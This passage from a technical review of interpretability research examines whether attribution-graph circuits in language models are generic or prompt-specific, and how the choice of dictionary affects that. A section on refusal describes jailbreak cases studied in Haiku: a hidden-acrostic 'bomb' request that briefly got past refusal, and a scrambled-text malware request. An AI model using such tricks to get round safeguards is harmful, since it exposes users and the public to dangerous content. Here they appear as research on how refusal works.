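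Their results from the training of another model, OLMo-2-1B, make recurrence look even less like evidence of a working algorithm, because the same parts can rank highly on prompt after prompt before the model can do the task. The share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in at least 95% of a task's prompts was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, when it reached 44% to 67%, depending on the task. At that stage, the model was still close to chance on addition, the colour questions, and the easy and hard science questions.

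The objection applies more to some of the earlier studies than to others. Most of the overlap in Li and Subramani's circuits comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks are MLP blocks, and the other three are attention heads. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. They point out that in GPT-2 Small, the circuit for another task, choosing a later year, shares essentially no heads with the two-names circuit, so overlap between heads isn't inevitable. Their repair of the colour circuit also supports a shared algorithm, however the overlap is interpreted.

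The test on Llama-2-7B is more open to doubt. The researchers compared their chosen heads with random parts of the model, but they ran the test on maths-related prompts. If removing the same heads also made the model fail at translation, for example, we could learn little about addition from its failure at addition. The roles that Lan and colleagues found for individual heads in GPT-2 Small are better evidence, because they occur in the same order and serve the same purpose in all three series.

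*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when Gemma-3-12B judges the quality of text, the circuits for any two judging tasks share about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the data for one task overlapped at least as much as those for different tasks, so the sharing isn't a product of small samples. These comparisons don't show whether a task without judging would use the same components.

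*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, 73% of the task-related attention heads it identified were common to both types of prompt. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. However, the same head often produced different outputs on different tasks.

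A test of function can help where counting can't. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) runs task A with only the circuit for task B intact, and replaces activity on all other connections with activity from a corrupted prompt. If $F(A,B)$ is the resulting faithfulness to the full model, the score is

$$\frac{F(A,B)}{F(A,A)}$$

The score is a ratio because even A's own circuit may not fully reproduce the model's behaviour. If B's circuit reaches 0.6 and A's own reaches 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

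Such a score can mislead when two tasks have similar answers. In *Circuit Compositions*, the circuit for copying scored 0.64 on the task of swapping the first and last symbols, because most of the output is the same in both tasks. It scored 0.01 on the symbols that differ. To show that two related tasks share an algorithm, researchers would want one task's circuit to work on the parts of the other where the answers differ, and to fail on unrelated tasks.

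Li and Subramani point out that their own criticism assumes different tasks should have distinct circuits, whereas models may generalise precisely because they develop parts that support many behaviours. For instance, a model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt by applying the same operations for finding and linking information to new material. One of the three heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B fits this idea. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task, 47% on the words "true" and "false" in the logic task, and 47% on the names in the two-names task. A head that finds the relevant words on such different tasks helps explain how the model does each one, unlike the head that mostly attends to the start-of-text marker. Both heads would count as generic, and a researcher can tell them apart only by looking at what they do.

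### A common core in graphs for one concept

Palit and colleagues looked for recurrence in actual attribution graphs, with cross-layer transcoder features as nodes. Their graphs lead back from a probe for a concept instead of from the next token. They compared how often the most predictive features and random features recur, and concluded that the graphs for one concept share a core of features but otherwise differ. They present this as a refinement of Chen and colleagues' finding that very different circuits can perform the same task. On this view, a model can detect a concept in many ways that share a few important features.

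The content of the core varies a good deal. For toxicity, the core is concrete and appears early, with two features in the first layer carrying most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and appears in about half of the prompts, and the other responds to strong expletives and slurs. These features look like generic parts of toxicity detection, and they suggest that much of it consists of recognising particular words.

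The case is weaker for reasoning. One feature appeared in the graphs for 71 prompts that require several facts and in none of the graphs for prompts that require only one. But it responds to comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual", so it detects a form of question that happens to be common in the reasoning set. Similarly, a leading feature for detecting false statements responds to place names, and many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. Both features recur, but they might not in a set with different questions or different kinds of falsehood.

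The core of recurring features may therefore partly reflect the datasets. Tracing graphs for the same concept on a second, differently written set of prompts would help show which features still appear. The comparison with random features also doesn't measure how large the core is, because the researchers chose the features for their predictive power before counting them.

Some features are also shared between two outputs on the same prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the truthfulness probe's score averaged about 42. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score by 12. Removing those that also appeared in the graph for the next token lowered it by 39 and changed that token in 67% of cases. For the toxicity probe, the two groups mattered about equally. Continuing the text thus seems to share more features with judging truthfulness than with detecting toxicity.

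### Connections that hold across prompts

Features can recur without being connected in the same way, so researchers also need to know which connections recur. In principle, they could read these from the weights of the replacement model without tracing any prompts. Only the direct route along the residual stream has a fixed weight, however. For a source $i$ at layer $\ell_i$ and a target $j$ at layer $\ell_j$, it is

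$$V_{ij} = \left(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} W_{dec,i}^{\ell_i \to \ell}\right)^{T} W_{enc,j}$$

This is the virtual weight with the attention routes left out. It adds up everything the source writes before the target's layer and measures how well the total matches what the target responds to.

Large weights can join features that are never active together, a problem called interference. It arises because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the vectors of unrelated features can happen to point in similar directions.

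In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some made sense, such as the connections to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, but many others led to features with no clear relation to games.

One solution is to look only at features that are active in a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, this left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections between them were easy to interpret. The other solution is the correction for co-activation described earlier, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It refines a simpler measure, expected residual attribution (ERA):

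$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[a_j > 0]\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

ERA is the source's average direct contribution to the target over all the text, counting only tokens where the target is active. It is close to the average of the direct edges in many attribution graphs. But weak activity is often hard to interpret, because a feature may respond weakly to many unrelated things. TWERA therefore gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active.

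Suppose a target feature has an activation of 2 on ten tokens, and a source feature with a virtual weight of 0.5 has an activation of 4 on five of them. The source contributes 2 on half of the target's tokens and nothing on the others, so its TWERA is 1. A second source has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active together with the target, so its TWERA is 0. The first source therefore ranks above the second by TWERA, although its virtual weight is lower.

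When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many of the unrelated ones disappeared, while the similar feature and the frisbee feature remained. But the correction can also rank very weak connections highly, and the researchers found many cases where a tiny virtual weight became a large TWERA. For example, a third source with a virtual weight of only 0.01 would also have a TWERA of 1 if it were active at 100 whenever the target was active. A high TWERA can therefore mean that one feature strongly drives another, or mainly that the two tend to occur in the same text. TWERA is a good way to find candidates for recurring connections, but researchers still need to test them by intervention.

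### Many harms and a common refusal

Anthropic's researchers used TWERA to study how Haiku refuses harmful requests, starting from a feature that is active on many kinds of harmful request. The features that feed into it often represent particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems, and are also active in ordinary text outside chats. The features it feeds into are involved in refusing. Many bespoke features thus feed into a smaller number of generic ones, somewhat as several lookup features feed into the one for sums that end in 5.

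To check this against attribution graphs, the researchers traced 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential on the prompts that Haiku refused, and TWERA showed strong connections among them. This is one of the few cases in which counting features across many prompts and mapping the prompt-independent weights identify the same generic features. The vectors these features write to the residual stream fall loosely into several groups with different meanings, so refusal seems to involve more than one yes-or-no judgement.

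All the prompts in this family were harmful, so the count can't show whether some of the features would recur just as often on harmless requests. Repeating the count with harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones would help answer this.

The researchers suggest that the structure develops in two stages. The model would first form separate features for many kinds of harm while learning from ordinary text. Later training as an assistant would connect these to general features for harmful requests, which lead to refusals. In support, they report that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. This is fairly weak evidence, because a dictionary trained without chats would probably miss features active mainly in chats, regardless of when the model learned them.

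A case in which Haiku failed to refuse shows how much the generic features depend on the bespoke ones. The user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words, and asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then broke off in the next sentence. Just after it wrote the word, the features related to harmful requests were active only weakly, if at all.

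The researchers then activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, at ten times the strength it reached later. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse at once. Activating general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The refusal features were available throughout, but Haiku first had to combine the weapon and the request for instructions into the idea of making a bomb.

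## How the choice of dictionary and grouping changes the count

The features that recur in Haiku's refusals all came from one dictionary. If Anthropic's researchers had trained another dictionary on the same model, it would have contained different features, and perhaps more or fewer of them would have recurred. The generic share might therefore depend as much on the dictionary as on the model.

### Splitting and absorption

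Larger dictionaries often have several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an apostrophe feature that splits into variants for different contexts.

Ameisen and colleagues found signs of splitting among the "say X" features in Haiku. No feature was active on all twelve of their prompts that lead to "during", as a true "say during" feature would be. This test is strict, since a feature active on eleven prompts would fail it. The features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. This trend is more informative, because only the dictionary changed, not the model.

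The narrow features may still reflect real differences, such as distinct contexts that call for "during". But training can also favour splitting a feature into narrower ones that correspond to nothing in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower combined loss for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two features.

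Splitting lowers the generic share. In the invented Dallas example, "capital" and "say a capital" recurred in every graph for the state-capital family, with influences of 0.20 and 0.25, so $G$ was 0.45. Suppose a larger dictionary splits "say a capital" into three features of equal influence, each present on a third of the family's prompts. The generic share is then

$$G = 0.20 + 3 \times \frac{0.25}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.28$$

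although the model is exactly the same. The result would also be 0.28 if only one of the three were active on the Dallas prompt and had the whole 0.25.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's work and leaves a gap in it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Shi and colleagues explain the cause with a construction by Chanin and colleagues (2025). Suppose a model represents any capital with the vector $w_1$, and adds $w_2$ when the capital is Austin. A dictionary has a general feature that writes $w_1$ and an Austin feature that writes $w_2 + \delta w_1$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. On Austin prompts, the general feature has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the Austin feature has an activation of 1. Together they write

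$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

so the reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$. But the total activation falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. A penalty on total activation therefore favours $\delta = 1$, at which the general feature is silent on Austin and active for every other capital. This shows how absorption can lower the loss, but not that training always leads to it.

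Chanin and colleagues found a case of feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the correct letter's lead over other letters by more than 6 logits, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity, though the tests covered only first-letter spelling.

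Absorption can reduce the generic share more than splitting does. If "say Austin" absorbed "say a capital" on the Dallas prompt, it would have both features' influence, and $G$ would fall to 0.20.

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. With too few features, they merge concepts that tend to occur together, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. A small dictionary might have one feature for US states instead of separate features for Texas and California. That feature would recur in every graph, and $G$ would rise to 0.65 if the influences stayed the same. But it couldn't explain why the answer is "Austin", so part of the computation would move into error nodes, which $G$ leaves out. A high generic share therefore means little unless the graph also has a good replacement score.

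### Putting the pieces back together

Analysts usually deal with splitting by grouping the pieces into a supernode. For example, they might group the three parts of "say a capital" and count the group as present whenever any part is. If every prompt in the family has at least one part, the group recurs in every graph and $G$ returns to 0.45. If all three parts are present only on the same third of the prompts, $G$ stays at 0.28.

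But an analyst could keep grouping. Combining the features for Texas, California and the other states into one group, "the state in question", would raise $G$ to 0.65. Grouping "say Austin" with the features for other capitals would raise it to 0.85, and grouping the cities would raise it to 1. Each group would have a sensible label, but the final, entirely generic graph would no longer show what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland.

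One possible rule is to group features only if swapping one for another leaves the answer unchanged. The features that make up "say a capital" might pass this test. The Texas and California features would fail, since replacing Texas with California made Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead.

Ameisen and colleagues group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their connections, depending on the mechanism they want to explain. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They point out that grouping makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method applies the same rules to every graph, but people still had to choose the rules.

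Grouping usually relies on labels too, and these can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every possible sum. Ameisen and colleagues say they made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from text examples alone. Besides their mistake over the "_6 + _9" feature, they struggled to distinguish features for approximate numbers at different scales. They expect more mistakes in areas such as refusal, where there may be dozens of similar features and no complete table to check them against. A label like "harmful request" may cover features with quite different functions at different depths.

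People can also find patterns where none exist. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the internal activity of the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the model, and even weaker evidence that two features belong together.

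### Cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries

The type of dictionary affects the number of nodes. On an analogy prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Much of the difference comes from amplification, such as the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve its influence. A cross-layer feature can do this at many layers while counting as one node.

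The effect on the generic share $G$ depends on which concepts the model amplifies. If the Texas feature in the invented example became a chain of three features, each with an influence of 0.20, $G$ would fall from 0.45 to 0.32. If the "capital" feature became such a chain instead, $G$ would rise to 0.61.

Per-layer graphs can also show steps that cross-layer graphs hide. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents its mechanism.

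The sparsity penalty may make such omissions more likely. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. If a feature with activation $a$ writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $n$ layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{n}\,w$. Leaving out the constant $\lambda$, we can compare the cost of this one feature with that of $n$ separate features that each write to one layer:

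$$\tanh(c\sqrt{n}\,w\,a) \quad \text{compared with} \quad n\tanh(c\,w\,a)$$

A single feature that writes to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one layer, while four separate features incur four times the penalty. The lower penalty is useful when all four layers do the same job, but it also favours a dictionary that skips a real intermediate step.

For example, suppose one layer of a model detects that a 6 and a 9 are being added, and a later layer uses this to compute that the sum ends in 5. A cross-layer "_6 + _9" feature could write the later layer's output directly, so the dictionary wouldn't need a "sum ends in 5" feature. The reconstruction could still be accurate, but the graph would omit a step shared by five pairs of digits and keep one that serves a single pair, so the mechanism would look more bespoke than it is. Haiku's graph does contain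 a "sum ends in 5" feature, so its dictionary didn't skip this step completely.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern consistent with this argument in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder that keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token, whichever layers they are in. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, had 12 to 14 active features. Layer 3 had 13.8, even though early layers are easy to reconstruct. The last layer had 0.9. The researchers attribute this to early features being able to write to every later layer with little drawback.

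They also trained a cross-layer transcoder with JumpReLU, the activation function that Anthropic uses. The number of active features per layer then ranged from 1.35 to 28.49, so the rule for choosing active features can change which layers dominate a graph. In Gemma, shared features carried much more of the influence in early layers than in late ones, so a dictionary that puts more of its features in early layers could make a graph of the same model look more generic.

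More direct evidence of skipping is preliminary. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They think this suggests that the cross-layer connections don't match the model's own computation. However, a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

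Per-layer transcoders are not a clearly better standard. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in the 18-layer model and compared the effects with each type of replacement model's predictions. Both types predicted the direction of the effects about equally well. The per-layer version had a smaller error one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries its error grew slightly faster over the layers after that.

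### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can judge a dictionary better when they already know something about the mechanism it should recover. Before attribution graphs, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features would recover this mechanism.

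The interpretability company found relevant features, but some were much narrower than the neurons. It traced the sentence about 1711, then measured which years each feature promoted for about 100 starting years. One feature had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and mainly promoted years from 1710 to 1730. Another had an effect only for 1711. Others were too broad to distinguish years after the starting year from years before it. One of the most influential features promoted later years, especially those after 1760, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 1762 as the end of a war that started in 1790.

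On this evidence, a mechanism that looks generic when described in neurons can look more like a lookup table when described in dictionary features. But Goodfire chose its features from the graph for a single prompt, which favours features specific to 1711. The earlier study combined results from many prompts, and Goodfire suggests that doing the same with features might reveal a cleaner circuit.

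The labels were also uncertain. The broad feature's text examples suggest that it compares numbers, since it is active before the largest year in a list, but its measured effect hardly depended on the starting year. The "1711" feature had the opposite problem, as its text examples included many other numbers. Goodfire could not explain the disagreement but suggested that measuring each feature's effect separately may miss how features work together. Until someone resolves this, the same feature could count as either generic or bespoke.

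One feature promotes even years after odd ones in this task, but in ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". It may therefore represent opposites in general. If so, it is generic across very different texts, but it contributes little to deciding which year is later.

### Features that match single neurons

If a narrow feature closely matches one of the model's own neurons, it is probably more than a product of training the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such matches in 13 open per-layer transcoders. They call a feature a neuron feature if both what it responds to and what it writes match the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in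 attribution graphs for all but one transcoder. In early layers, they made up at most a third.

Most of the transcoder features involved in addition in Llama are neuron features, so the table-like steps in that model are less likely to be artefacts of the transcoder.

A neuron and its matching feature can still differ in how generic they appear. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were typically active only a third as often as their neurons. If we count active units, the same mechanism would therefore look about three times as widely used in a neuron graph as in a feature graph. Some of this difference is probably misleading, because neurons are harder to interpret when they are weakly active.

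The features that don't match neurons are more doubtful. In the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to a small change in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining features. In one type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had also changed little from their random starting directions. Their typical cosine similarity to those directions was 0.48 after training, compared with almost zero for neuron features. In another type, most of the features still in use had moved far from their starting directions, whether they matched neurons or not.

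The other features aren't necessarily all artefacts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself for about 76% of them, while neurons almost never were. Gemma translates the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combines neurons like these into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts separately.

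Researchers can also make a dictionary more neuron-like by starting each feature at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this, the share of features that responded to roughly the same thing as a neuron, measured with a looser threshold of 0.5, rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. The match between features and neurons therefore depends partly on how training begins, so it can't be the only test of whether a feature is real.

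### Training the dictionary again

A simpler check is to retrain the same kind of dictionary from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for transcoders of five sizes on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, and looked for features in the first run that closely matched a feature in the second.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurred in the second run | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activity | Neuron features among those that recurred |
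|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 48% |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many features as the smallest, but only about twice as many recurred across training runs. Most of the features a larger dictionary adds are therefore specific to one run. If many of them are also active on only a few prompts, a larger dictionary will make graphs look more bespoke by adding features that a second run wouldn't reproduce.

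The share of features that recur between runs varies with the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches between runs for 92% of features in a sparse autoencoder with 512 features, 87% in one with 4,096 and 54% in one with 32,768. The largest of the three also allowed twice as many active features at once, so its size may not explain the whole drop. But nearly half of its features had a match in every larger dictionary the researchers compared, so some features recur across dictionary sizes as well as across runs.

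Two runs can also agree about a model without sharing individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable features carried most of the useful signal. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same part of the model's activity in each run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If two runs captured the same information through different features, a count of matching features would show no overlap.

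A small difference can also decide whether a feature appears in a graph. Many dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the others to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied such autoencoders, most of which keep 16 of 32,768 features, on small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next layer kept. Li also translated graphs from one training run into the features of another. Much of a graph disappeared when Li kept only the features that the second run had selected, and the missing part lay on features just below the cut-off.

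The cut-off affects the generic share because $G$ counts a feature as either present or absent. A feature that narrowly misses the cut-off on half of a family's prompts counts as recurring on only the other half, even if its score hardly varies. The size of this problem depends on the selection rule. In an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off made up only 5% of the change after a removal, compared with 73% to 84% in the dictionaries with a fixed limit.

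### Dictionaries with several levels

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers need dictionaries in which broad and narrow features can coexist. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, is one attempt. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, it has to reconstruct the model's activity several times, using longer and longer initial sections of its feature list. If the sections contain $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ features, the reconstruction from section $i$ is

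$$\hat{x}^{(m_i)} = D_{1:m_i}\,z_{1:m_i} + b$$

where $z_{1:m_i}$ holds the activations of the first $m_i$ features, $D_{1:m_i}$ holds the vectors they write, and $b$ is a constant. The first section must work without the rest, so its features tend to be broad. Those added later can be more specific. A dictionary like this might keep a general "say a capital" feature early in the list and add narrower versions later. Researchers could then report a generic share for each level instead of one that depends on the size of the dictionary.

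*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries had much less feature splitting and absorption than other types in tests on Gemma-2-2B. But they don't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. *Tree SAE* (2026) says that earlier hierarchical dictionaries, including Matryoshka ones, learn features independently and can't show which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. So an analyst would still have to decide which narrow features belong under "say a capital".

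Shi and colleagues object that the dictionary's training imposes the levels in advance, so finding broad and narrow features doesn't show that the model itself organises its concepts that way. A generic share calculated at the broadest level could be high only because the researchers required a small set of features to cover everything.

### Which judgements survive a change of tools

Judgements about a feature's role are most secure when researchers have tested that role by intervention. The same six groups appeared in the Dallas graph whether the nodes were Haiku's cross-layer features or Llama's neurons, and swapping Texas for California gave "Sacramento" in both Haiku and Gemma. These results come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the dictionary, but a quirk of one dictionary is unlikely to have produced the same roles in all three models. In Llama, a single "say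 a capital" neuron also affected the answers to most of fifty questions, so its generic role doesn't depend on how an analyst groups the nodes.

The order of features from generic to bespoke is fairly secure too, provided researchers compare them within one dictionary and use the same grouping rule throughout. "Capital" should help with more questions about states than "Texas" does in any reasonable dictionary. Splitting could reverse the order of individual features, but it is much less likely to reverse the order of whole groups.

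Exact shares and counts of features or steps change with the dictionary and the way features are grouped. A share such as 53% for questions about US states applies to one dictionary, one way of grouping and one pruning threshold, and a different figure from another study may reflect any of these choices.

Evidence that features are bespoke is usually weaker than evidence that they are generic, because splitting, absorption, cut-offs and differences between runs can all hide a mechanism that many prompts share. Small dictionaries and loose grouping can exaggerate how much prompts share, but researchers can check for this by using a larger dictionary and not grouping its features. If a feature still recurs and does the same job, the case for calling it generic is fairly strong.

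## What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given and shows only active features, so it would have gaps even with a perfect dictionary for the MLP blocks. Real dictionaries also leave some activity unexplained, and researchers publish only some of the graphs they make. Each of these omissions could make the share of generic features look higher or lower than it is.

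### Missing attention

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to "say Sally" features and to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not how the model found it. Earlier work on small models suggests that an induction head found the name. An induction head attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word, so at the second "Aunt" it would attend to "Sally".

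In another example, the model must choose the year World War II ended from options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand for three features that are active on correct options and affected the answer.

In both cases, the graph shows the content that changes from prompt to prompt but omits a procedure that may stay the same. If there were fifty versions of the Aunt Sally text, each with a different name, the features for each name would appear in only one graph. This part of the graphs would then have a generic share near zero, even if the same attention heads found the name in all fifty.

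Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. A head scores each pair of positions: a query, which receives information, and a key, from which the information might come. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at these positions, and a dictionary describes both as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

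$$x_q^{T}\,W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\;v_i^{T}\,W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key, and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's fixed weights. For example, if the two activations are 2 and 3 and the weight between the features is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method explains scores better than it explains attention, because the attention a position receives also depends on the scores at other positions, and a low score at one of those can matter as much as a high score at the position itself.

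The researchers also calculated how much each attention head contributes to each edge. This is impractical in a transcoder graph, where the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they used residual-stream features at every layer instead. This makes the steps through MLP blocks nonlinear again.

For "Sally", the important heads favored names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the key input of 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. The missing mechanism is therefore partly specific to relatives, though part of it could work for any titled name.

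On the multiple-choice question, the heads always attend somewhat to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Moving these features from option B to another option changed Haiku's answer.

The method also showed why the antonym graphs understate some generic features. In French, the edges from "small" to "large" pass through a limited set of heads, and features for the idea of an opposite help direct those heads. When the researchers suppressed these features in the query input, Haiku began giving synonyms of "small".

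Yes-or-no questions provided the clearest case of reuse. One set of attention heads responds when a statement is correct, as in "a banana is yellow", and another responds when it is incorrect, as in "a banana is red". The same two sets distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, but different features direct them. Colour and banana features matter for the banana statements, and features for numbers five apart matter for the sums.

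*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in how the multiple-choice head behaves on ordinary text. None of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, as in multiple choice, it copied content that the model had marked as relevant, but a completely different set of features directed it in each setting. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, though they checked only a handful of examples and couldn't define the function precisely enough to test it. The mechanism would look generic across all three settings if we counted heads, but bespoke to each if we counted the features that direct the head.

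Counting heads can also exaggerate reuse. Luger and colleagues describe a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the parts of a long word, and successive line breaks. It would recur across very different texts without serving the same function. *HeadVis* also describes a head that seems to apply one rule to many places. In 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. The rule is generic, but the head can apply it only because its inputs and weights distinguish each country's cities from the rest.

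Researchers may therefore need smaller units than heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a layer's attention heads with many simpler ones, called Lorsa heads, only a few of which are active on each token. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces that Neuronpedia can now make graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa heads as nodes, and shows one for the Dallas question. Such graphs would let researchers recalculate the generic share with attention included, but the announcement gives no figures for how often Lorsa heads recur.

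Another approach is to train the model further to make its attention sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained this way. Explaining 90% of the attention behind the edges in the sparse model's graphs took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. A reusable step in an ordinary model may therefore be spread over many heads that each look unimportant.

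Leaving out attention probably lowers the generic share. This is an inference from evidence that some heads serve more than one kind of question, and that evidence comes from attention patterns and feature attributions, not from interventions on each kind. Counting the features that direct the heads could weaken or even reverse this effect. Most open tools still freeze attention, and Draye and colleagues list attention attribution as a next step for their library.

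### Unexplained activity

The largest Haiku dictionary has a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes stand for the missing activity, and researchers can't trace a path back beyond them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing malware. Refusal features are active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal.

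A generic share calculated from this graph would mostly reflect the refusal features, which recur on many harmful requests. The share would leave out whatever Haiku did to process this particular request. If errors usually hide the narrow part of a mechanism, the generic share will be too high.

There is a good argument that attribution graphs often leave out bespoke features. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. Rare concepts seem most likely to lack a feature, because a feature lowers the training loss only on text where it is useful. Suppose a feature for capitals helps on one token in 10,000, while a feature for one small town helps equally on one token in a million. The capital feature then lowers the average loss a hundred times as much, so training will favour it when features are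 scarce.

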